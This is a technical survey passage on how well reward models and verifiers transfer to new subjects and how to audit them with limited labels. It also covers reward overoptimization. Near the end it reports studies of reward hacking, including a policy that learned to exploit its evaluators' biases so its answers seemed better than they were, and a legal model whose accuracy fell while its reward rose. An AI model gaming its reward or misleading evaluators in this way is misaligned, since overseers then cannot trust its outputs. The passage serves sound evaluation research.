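Training a reward model on code seems to transfer surprisingly well to other subjects in *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The training data were 52,574 pairs of programs, each with one program that passed every test and one that failed at least one test, plus some pairs in which the worse program solved a different problem. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, before and after this training.

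| Size | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Hard pairs | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 69.6 → 74.4 | 71.4 → 74.7 | 72.3 → 73.1 | 54.5 → 61.5 | 92.8 → 91.7 |
| 4 billion | 78.2 → 80.4 | 73.6 → 79.0 | 74.4 → 76.3 | 64.4 → 69.2 | 92.1 → 92.9 |
| 8 billion | 80.6 → 83.0 | 75.0 → 79.9 | 73.6 → 76.9 | 67.0 → 71.8 | 91.8 → 92.5 |

CodeScaler, though, started as Skywork-Reward-V2, which was already a strong general-purpose reward model. The results therefore show that training on code can improve such a model, but not that it can produce one. AceCodeRM-7B, another reward model for code, scored only 66.7% on chat and 65.3% on mathematics.

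At every size, accuracy rose more in mathematics than in code, so CodeScaler must have learned much that wasn't specific to code. Most of the improvement came on RM-Bench's hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style. Training on programs that either pass or fail may have taught the reward model to give less weight to style, which would help in any subject. The training didn't completely remove the bias toward elaborate responses, since CodeScaler's top-scoring programs were on average 28% longer when they were wrong than when they were right.

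### Between checkable problems and open conversation

The studies so far mostly measure how well a verifier selects responses. Using it for reinforcement learning adds another kind of transfer, because a language model trained on one subject can improve in others. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the prompts and the reward. They trained copies of a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. The reward came either from a program that compared the final answer with an answer key, or from a general reward model that never saw the key.

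| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer key | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

On the mathematics prompts, the reward model nearly matched the answer key, but training on conversation raised the mathematics score just as much. Even 1,000 conversational prompts raised it to 76.4. Presumably the language model could already do most of this mathematics, and almost any sensible training brought the ability out. A team therefore can't conclude from a higher downstream mathematics score that its reward model judges mathematics accurately.

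Training with an answer key still gave slightly better results than conversational training on the hardest competition problems (14.3 versus 11.7). But it raised the conversation score to 35.1 at most, even with prompts from many subjects. Training with the reward model did little better on mathematics prompts, but it raised the conversation score to 47.8 with multi-subject prompts and 61.2 with conversational ones. A different judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave lower scores but still put conversational training clearly ahead of training with a key.

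### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

When a mathematical verifier does well on code, at least four explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions of how well it will do on a subject like law.

| Explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Mathematics taught a checking skill that also works on code | Retrain on the same solutions with the step labels shuffled, and see whether the success on code disappears |
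| The base model could already judge code | Test the base model's own judgments before training, then repeat the experiment with a base model that is weak at code |
| The code verifier had worse labels | Train both verifiers on equal amounts of data labelled by the same method |
| The base model had seen the test problems | Use problems published after its pretraining ended |

If the verifier's advantage comes from its checking skill, it might help with law wherever legal reasoning resembles a calculation. If the advantage comes from the base model's knowledge, the verifier should help wherever that knowledge includes the relevant law. An advantage due to better labels or familiar test problems would give no reason to expect the verifier to succeed in law.

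Some evidence suggests that the base model matters. Zeng and colleagues also built a version of VersaPRM from a language model specialized in mathematics, and it did worse than the version built on Llama despite the same multi-subject training. They attribute this to the specialized model's weaker general knowledge, although the two base models also come from different families.

Label quality also matters. Zhu and colleagues trained a second reward model on programs whose labels came from automatically generated tests. Language models trained with it scored 11.6 on Codeforces problems, compared with 16.0 for those trained with CodeScaler. The comparison used only code, so it doesn't show how label quality affects transfer to other subjects.

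Lee and colleagues checked whether outcome verifiers were relying on memorized answers by keeping the final step of each mathematical solution and replacing the earlier steps with steps from other solutions. The verifiers became much less accurate, so they weren't just recognizing the right final answer. The same check would be easy to run on a verifier in a new subject. None of these studies ran the shuffled-label test, which would give the most direct evidence of a shared skill.

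### Whether anyone could have predicted these results

A measure of distance between subjects would have correctly predicted the broad pattern in MMLU-Pro, with physics and chemistry ahead of law and philosophy. It couldn't have predicted the reversal that Hou and colleagues found, because it doesn't include the reward model's size. It would also have predicted that CodeScaler would improve most on code.

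The difference in solution length between training and test data is a more promising predictor, at least for one type of verifier. Lee and colleagues measured this difference for each test subject using the Wasserstein distance. Process reward models that write critiques tended to gain less over majority voting as the distance grew, with a correlation of −0.625. With only 14 subjects, the 95% interval runs from about −0.87 to −0.14. For the other three types of verifier, the correlations were between 0.05 and 0.35, so the distance didn't predict their failures.

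The difference comes from how the training data was made. A language model wrote the critiques, and Lee and colleagues discarded those that disagreed with the step labels. The language model made more mistakes on long solutions, so few critiques of them were kept, and the verifier trained mostly on short solutions. A team can check for this without target labels by comparing solution lengths in the training data and the new subject before deployment. But Lee and colleagues examined length to explain a failure they had already seen, so the correlation still needs to be tested on new subjects.

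Another verifier's results may be a better guide. In the MMLU-Pro table, the gains of Math-Shepherd and the newer Qwen verifier have a correlation of about 0.85 across the seven subjects other than mathematics. From Math-Shepherd's results alone, one could have correctly predicted that the Qwen verifier would help most in physics and chemistry. However, the correlation's 95% interval is wide, from about 0.3 to 0.98, and both verifiers scored the same solutions, which makes their results more alike. Such results also exist only for subjects with an answer key, where a team could test its own verifier directly.

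None of the studies tested whether the base model's own preferences between responses predict transfer to a new subject. Those preferences did predict transfer across many of the shifts in the previous section.

### Reference answers and executable tests

A verifier needs much less subject knowledge if it can see the right answer. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a verifier trained to read a question, a reference answer and a response, and decide whether the response matches the reference. For the accident claim, the reference answer would be that the claim is out of time. The verifier would only have to recognise that "the court should dismiss the claim as too late" means the same thing, which it can do without knowing the time limit.

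Its largest version was 95.1% accurate on general knowledge, 91.8% on science and 84.1% on mathematics. The test cases were difficult because Liu and colleagues had removed responses on which several smaller models agreed. Mathematics was the hardest of these subjects, probably because one formula can take many equivalent forms. An equivalent expression can also be wrong if the question asks for a simplified one and it isn't simplified.

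The form of the answer also affects accuracy. Most models verified multiple-choice answers well, but on sequences, where every item has to match, none of the comparison models scored above 40 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false matches. A team forecasting how a reference-based verifier will do in a new subject should therefore look at the mix of answer types as well as the subject.

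The more important forecast is coverage, the share of target questions that the verifier can check. Liu and colleagues left out proofs, open-ended problems and numerical answers with no clear tolerance. If 30% of a team's legal questions have a short definite answer and the rest ask for an opinion, a verifier with 95% accuracy on the first group gives a correct verdict on only 28.5% of all the questions. To estimate coverage, the team can sort a random sample of questions by the type of answer they need, which requires no judgments of quality. With 200 questions and a true coverage of 30%, the margin of error is about six percentage points.

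Executable tests have a second kind of coverage, which is the range of inputs they check. A function that averages a list by dividing its sum by its length will pass a test on the list [2, 4], which runs every line, but it crashes on an empty list. KodCode, a large set of programming problems with machine-generated tests, requires the tests to run every branch of the reference program, but they can still miss inputs like this. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, a language model trained on KodCode's tests averaged 33.5 on four benchmarks, compared with 37.0 for one trained on problems with carefully verified tests. The problems also differed, so the tests may not explain the whole difference in scores.

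A trained verifier can even be a better reward than the tests that produced its labels. Training on the verified problems with CodeScaler's scores raised the average from 37.0 to 38.6 for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 39.1 to 43.4 for a 14-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gains to its graded scores, which distinguish between programs that would all fail a test suite. However, the results were on code, the subject CodeScaler was trained on.

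In a new subject such as law, a team can find the gaps in a reference-based verifier more easily than those in a trained verifier, because it can see which questions have no reference answer. A trained verifier scores every legal opinion, including those it can't score accurately. The team could use reference answers where they exist and the trained verifier only for the remaining questions, where lawyers most need to check its accuracy.

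## Deciding whether to deploy: labelled audits and optimization pressure

A team that can pay for labels from the target context can test the reward model there instead of relying on a forecast. Suppose a company has a reward model trained on English judgments and wants to use it for Korean medical advice. A language model would write 16 drafts of each answer, and the reward model would pick the one that users see. Korean doctors could check the reward model's choices, but their time is expensive. The company could sensibly work in the following order.

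1. Fix the use and the lowest acceptable accuracy. The company writes down which language model produces the drafts, how many it produces, and the accuracy below which it would rather show users a single unselected draft. Say this is 70% agreement with doctors. A limit set in advance is harder to lower after a disappointing result.
2. Screen the candidates cheaply. The company rejects any reward model whose base model barely knows Korean, or that fails a rehearsal on labelled medical questions in another language. Source rankers and label-free estimates are also useful at this stage.
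3. Label an audit sample of real Korean questions, with drafts from the language model that will be used.
4. Test the reward model under the intended optimization, which here means best-of-16 selection.
5. Deploy, restrict, retrain or decline.

### How many labels an audit needs

If a reward model picks the doctors' preferred response in a share $p$ of $n$ randomly chosen pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

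$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If measured accuracy is 75%, 200 labels give a margin of error of 6 points. The company then knows only that accuracy is probably between 69% and 81%, so it can't rule out a figure below its 70% minimum. With 800 labels, the margin is 3 points and the range is 72% to 78%, so the reward model passes.

Many audits won't need 800 labels, so the company can label 200 pairs first and continue to 800 only if the result is unclear. On 200 pairs, a measured accuracy of 85% has a range of 80% to 90%, which is a clear pass, and 60% has a range of 53% to 67%, which is a clear failure. The company should plan both checks in advance and use a slightly wider margin, because checking twice gives a bad reward model two chances to pass by luck.

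### What a forecast is worth in labels

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, turn the formula around to get the number of labels needed for a given standard error $\tau$:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\tau^2}.$$

This also lets us express how informative a forecast is as a number of labels. If forecasts of this kind have a typical error of 8 points, one forecast is as informative as about $0.1875/0.0064$, or 29 labels. The equivalent is 52 labels for a typical error of 6 points and 11 labels for 13 points. Errors of 6 and 13 points were roughly the best and worst results for predicting a large model's transfer from a smaller one's.

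The company can average the forecast with the audit, weighting each by its number of labels. If the forecast was 68% and the audit found 75% on 200 pairs, the combined estimate is

$$\frac{29 \times 68 + 200 \times 75}{229} \approx 74.1\%.$$

The forecast reduces the margin of error from 6.0 points to 5.6. Even this small benefit holds only if the 8-point error was measured on similar shifts. If every forecast for Korean is too high for the same reason, averaging will bias the result upward.

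For a single candidate, it usually makes sense to label right away. If a doctor takes ten minutes per pair, avoiding 29 labels saves about five hours of work, and a careful rehearsal could easily take an engineer longer than that.

The same 200 labelled pairs can test every reward model, so adding candidates doesn't by itself increase the labelling needed for the ordinary audit. But the highest scorer on a long list may have scored well partly by chance, so the company should confirm its choice on fresh pairs. Step 4 requires more labelling for each added candidate, because each reward model selects different drafts. With 20 candidates and 400 comparisons for each, doctors would have to make 8,000 judgments. If preliminary screening cuts the list to three, they make 1,200. Screening is also useful when there are many targets, such as 30 languages that would each need their own doctors.

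### Subgroups and rare, dangerous errors

An overall accuracy of 75% could hide much worse results on questions about children or pregnancy. If the 200 labels are spread evenly over five subgroups, each gets 40 and has a margin of error of 13 points. Reducing that to 6 points in all five would take 1,000 labels.

The company may therefore want to oversample an important subgroup, but it has to weight the results by each group's real share of questions. Suppose children's questions make up 10% of the traffic and half of the audit, and accuracy is 60% on them and 80% on the rest. The unweighted audit average is 70%, but accuracy on the real traffic would be 78%.

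Oversampling also makes the overall estimate less precise. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points when the labels were divided equally between the groups and 2.46 points when they were divided in proportion to group size. A simple random sample would have needed about 260 labels to match the smaller error, so grouping by confidence helped even though the stated confidence was often badly miscalibrated. For a reward model, the gap between its two scores could replace stated confidence.

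Random samples often miss rare errors. If the reward model makes a dangerous choice once in 1,000 pairs, an audit of 200 pairs has an 82% chance of missing it. When an audit of $n$ pairs finds no dangerous choice, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such choices is about $3/n$, or 1.5% for 200 pairs.

Best-of-n selection can make a rare error more common. If one draft in 1,000 recommends a dangerous dose and the reward model ranks such drafts above all others, 1.6% of users will see one under best-of-16 selection. The doctors should therefore also write a separate set of pairs in which one response contains a dangerous mistake. This set measures how often the reward model prefers the response with the mistake, not how often such mistakes occur, so the company should report the results separately.

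### Doctors who make mistakes

Doctors also mislabel some pairs. If each label is right with probability $r$, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, a true accuracy of $\theta$ produces a measured accuracy of

$$m = r\theta + (1-r)(1-\theta), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{m-(1-r)}{2r-1}.$$

With $r = 0.9$, a measured accuracy of 70% means a true accuracy of 75%. With 200 labels, the correction also widens the margin of error from 6.4 to 7.9 points. For the same margin of error, the company would need about 1.75 times as many labels as it would if the doctors made no errors.

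To estimate $r$ for the formula, the company can have a second doctor label some of the pairs. If $r$ is 0.9, labelling three times as many pairs once each gives a more precise estimate of accuracy than labelling every pair three times and taking the majority.

Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. If tired doctors and the reward model both favour the longer response, they will agree on pairs that both got wrong, and the audit will overestimate the reward model's accuracy. More labels from the same doctors won't reveal this, but a few experts who check each claim against clinical guidelines might.

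### Combining a few human labels with many model judgments

A language model can also act as a judge and say whether it agrees with each of the reward model's choices. Suppose it accepts 90% of the correct choices and 40% of the wrong ones. If it accepts 77.5% of all choices, the reward model's accuracy must be

$$\theta = \frac{0.775 - 0.40}{0.90 - 0.40} = 75\%.$$

The two acceptance rates must be estimated from human labels, and errors in them carry over into the result. Choi and colleagues worked out how many human labels this method needs compared with simply auditing the model. With the judge in this example, it needs about 2.6 times as many, even if the judge's verdicts are free. A judge that accepted 90% of correct choices and only 10% of wrong ones would need about a quarter fewer.

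Few real judges would have reduced the number of human labels needed for an audit. Choi and colleagues had eight language models check each other's answers, which gave 56 pairings. The judge would have saved labels in six pairings on text questions and in none on questions with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct audit. When most answers are correct, a judge can be accurate overall while accepting many of the wrong ones.

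That comparison uses human labels only to measure the judge's error rates, but it is more efficient to use them as direct evidence of accuracy too. In the example, 200 labelled pairs would typically give the following results.

| Judge's verdict on the reward model's choice | Pairs | Doctors agree with the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 155 | 135 (87.1%) |
| Rejects | 45 | 15 (33.3%) |

The company then runs the judge on 10,000 unlabelled pairs. If the judge accepts 74% of the reward model's choices on them, the labelled sample contained slightly too many easy pairs, and the corrected accuracy is $0.74 \times 87.1 + 0.26 \times 33.3$, or 73.1%. Used this way, the same mediocre judge makes 200 human labels about as informative as 270.

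*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) refines this approach for very small audits. The method estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, choosing the values that make the combined human and model labels most probable. With few human labels, the estimated error rates can drift to implausible values, so the method restricts them to ranges that the human labels support. This introduces some bias if the true rates lie outside those ranges. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that divides the examples by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to 30% compared with the strongest alternative, roughly the improvement expected from 40% more labels.

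These methods assume that the human-labelled pairs are a random sample. *AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) instead sends people the comparisons where it is least clear whether the judge agrees with human preferences. This is a good way to correct individual judgments, but accuracy on those comparisons would underestimate the judge's overall accuracy. The company should keep a separate random sample to measure accuracy.

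### Predicting the accuracy of a panel

Several models can also vote. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four language models from different developers answer each question independently and took the most common answer. A formula then predicted the panel's accuracy from the members' average accuracy, the correlation between their errors, and how often wrong members gave the same wrong answer. Across seven benchmarks, the predictions were off by an average of 2.8 points. The errors were largest on small sets of hard problems. For example, on a set of 30 competition problems, the formula predicted 53.1% and the panel scored 43.3%.

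The inputs to the formula come from labelled problems in the target subject, and a few hundred are enough. With 500 problems, the 90% range of the prediction was about 1.4 points either way, and with 198 it was about 5 points.

But someone with 500 labelled problems could also run the panel on them and measure its accuracy directly. By the ordinary sampling formula, the 90% range would then be about 1.5 points either way, so the prediction saves hardly any labels. Its advantage is that it can forecast the effect of adding a model to the panel. It also shows how often all the members will be wrong together. With average accuracy $a$, error correlation $\rho$ and $M$ members, that share is

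$$\prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1.$$

If a panel's four members are each 75% accurate and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on 0.4% of questions. With the average correlation of 0.47 that Liu measured between models from different developers, that share rises to 8.7%. When a question has many possible answers, members that are wrong often give different answers, and their disagreement is a sign of error. But judges that wrongly compare two responses all pick the same one, so a panel could unanimously approve the wrong response in about one pair in eleven. Liu tested panels that answer questions, so the formula may be less accurate for panels that judge responses.

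Liu also inspected six science questions that the whole panel seemed to get wrong and found that two had been misgraded. The company could recheck its reward model's apparent errors in the same way, but it should also recheck some apparent successes, because correcting apparent errors alone can only raise the measured accuracy.

### Why a passed audit can expire

An audit of random pairs tests the reward model on responses the language model usually writes, but users see only the responses the reward model scores highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible responses.

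| Response | How often the language model writes it | True quality | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward model misranks only pairs that include the bad response. It ranks 92% of random pairs of different responses correctly, so it would easily pass an audit. Best-of-n selection gives these averages.

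| Drafts | Score of the returned response | True quality | Chance of returning the bad response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 64 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 73% |

With four drafts, selection mostly replaces mediocre responses with good ones. With 64, the drafts usually include a bad response, and the reward model always scores it highest. The reward model's scores keep rising slightly, so they don't reveal the problem. If the company audited pairs of responses returned by best-of-64 selection, it would find that whenever one was worse, the reward model preferred it.

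One can measure how strongly best-of-n selection changes the responses by KL divergence. Rank all possible drafts by score and let $u$ be the share that score lower than the returned one. If scores never tie, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the divergence from an ordinary draft is

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats for 4 drafts, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. It doesn't take the reward model's quality into account, so it is useful for comparing amounts of optimization but can't show whether a particular amount is safe.

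### How often optimization makes responses worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton systematically studied this effect, called reward overoptimization or reward hacking, in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained other reward models on its preferences. As optimization against the trained models increased, the large model's scores eventually fell, both in best-of-n selection and in reinforcement learning. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the gap between the trained models' scores and the large model's followed predictable formulas.

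Optimization pressure doesn't always reduce true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible patterns: true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that errors cause a decline only if they are concentrated among the responses that selection favours.

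*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) checked how common this is. It examined 13 reward models on five tasks, using the responses with checkable answers that Frick and colleagues had collected for PPE. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average response. The other six were all on basic programming problems. On those problems, accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B was highest with two drafts and 5.9 points lower with 32. For three other reward models, accuracy with 32 drafts was 7.6 to 17.1 points below that of a random choice.

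Pairwise accuracy predicted these failures almost as well as a measure based only on the highest scores. This is encouraging for the ordinary audit, but the comparison is imprecise because there were so few failures. The failures also depended on the task, so a reward model that is safe for best-of-32 selection in mathematics may not be safe in programming.

Results for reinforcement learning are mixed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked the reward on 25,600 answers that a small language model generated during training. Over 100 training steps, the average reward stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy, so the language model never learned to exploit it. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while its reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set had fallen by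 43 points, and the answers had become longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety, since the logged value at step 45 was only about 0.007.

### Auditing the optimized outputs

The Korean audit should therefore have a second part, in which a doctor compares two answers to each of several hundred new questions, one chosen by best-of-16 selection and the other a single unselected draft, without knowing which is which. If the reward model adds nothing, the selected answer should win about half the time. With 400 comparisons the margin of error is about 5 points, so a 58% win rate would be convincing evidence of improvement, but 53% would not.

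If the company might use more drafts, it should test several draft counts. Gui and colleagues used half of the labelled prompts to choose a cap on the number of drafts and tested the cap on the other half. In the six weak combinations, the cap improved accuracy by an average of 9.2 points compared with using all 32 drafts, but across all 65 combinations the gain was less than one point. Results with 32 drafts don't reliably predict results with 64, because a fault that affects only the very highest scores may not appear at 32.

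For reinforcement learning, the team should repeat the comparison at several points during training and stop if the doctors' ratings fall while the reward keeps rising. The team should use new questions each round, or it will gradually choose whatever happens to do well on the old ones.

Optimized responses can also mislead the people who audit them. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) discusses an earlier experiment in which a language model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit its evaluators' biases, so its answers seemed better than they were. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a similar problem in a medical language model, whose training favoured long, detailed answers that look right to human evaluators but are less accurate on questions of factual recall. The Korean doctors should therefore check doses and diagnoses against a reference rather than rely on their general impression.

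### Choosing among reward models during training

A company with several plausible reward models could also let training decide between them. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *LASeR*, treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. For each batch of prompts, their method picks the reward model $k$ with the highest value of

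$$c^\top\hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1}c},$$

where the vector $c$ represents the prompts. The first term predicts how useful the reward model will be, based on earlier batches. The second is a bonus for reward models that the method has rarely tried on similar prompts. The chosen reward model ranks the language model's responses, the language model trains on those rankings, and the result updates the prediction.

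Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with four reward models and tested it on three sets of reasoning questions.

| How the reward model was chosen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32% |
| Response pairs on which the four agreed most | 75.41% |
| Best of the four on RewardBench | 74.87% |
| At random for each batch | 74.74% |
| Average of all four scores | 73.65% |

Choosing the reward model with the best benchmark score was hardly better than choosing at random. LASeR did better without needing to know in advance which reward model suited which prompts.

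LASeR doesn't need target labels because it judges a reward model's usefulness by the language model's training loss, where lower is better. A low loss shows that the reward model's preferences were easy to learn, but they can still be wrong. For example, a reward model that always prefers the longest answer is perfectly consistent, so LASeR might choose it often. If all four reward models were wrong about Korean doses, LASeR would have no good one to choose. The company could replace the training loss with doctors' verdicts, but it would have to pay for labels throughout training. LASeR can replace a forecast of which reward model to use, but the result still needs an audit.

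### Deploy, restrict, retrain or decline

Suppose the reward model is 75% accurate on the company's 800 labelled pairs overall, but only 58% accurate on the 100 pairs about children (range 48% to 68%). Best-of-16 selection beats a single draft in 58% of 400 comparisons, and the reward model nearly always rejects the dangerous answers the doctors wrote. The company could then use the reward model to choose among at most 16 drafts for questions about adults, and have doctors answer the questions about children.

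| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| Accuracy clearly above the limit, better answers after selection, no dangerous failures | Deploy with the number of drafts tested |
| Failure confined to a subgroup that the system can recognise | Restrict |
| Accuracy too low, but a model trained on affordable Korean labels does better | Retrain |
| Accuracy near chance or dangerous choices, with no affordable way to retrain | Decline |
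| Range of likely accuracy includes the limit | Label more pairs |

If the company retrains the reward model, some of the new labels should cover responses that the old one scored highly. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited labels on responses the policy wrote before training may not make a reward model accurate on those it writes afterwards. The company also needs a fresh audit sample, because testing the new reward model on examples it was trained on would overstate its accuracy.

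The company should repeat the audit whenever it replaces the language model that writes the drafts, because the old labels describe responses that users no longer see. A smaller sample may be enough if the new results are close to the old ones. Until the new results are available, the company can return single drafts or keep using the old language model.
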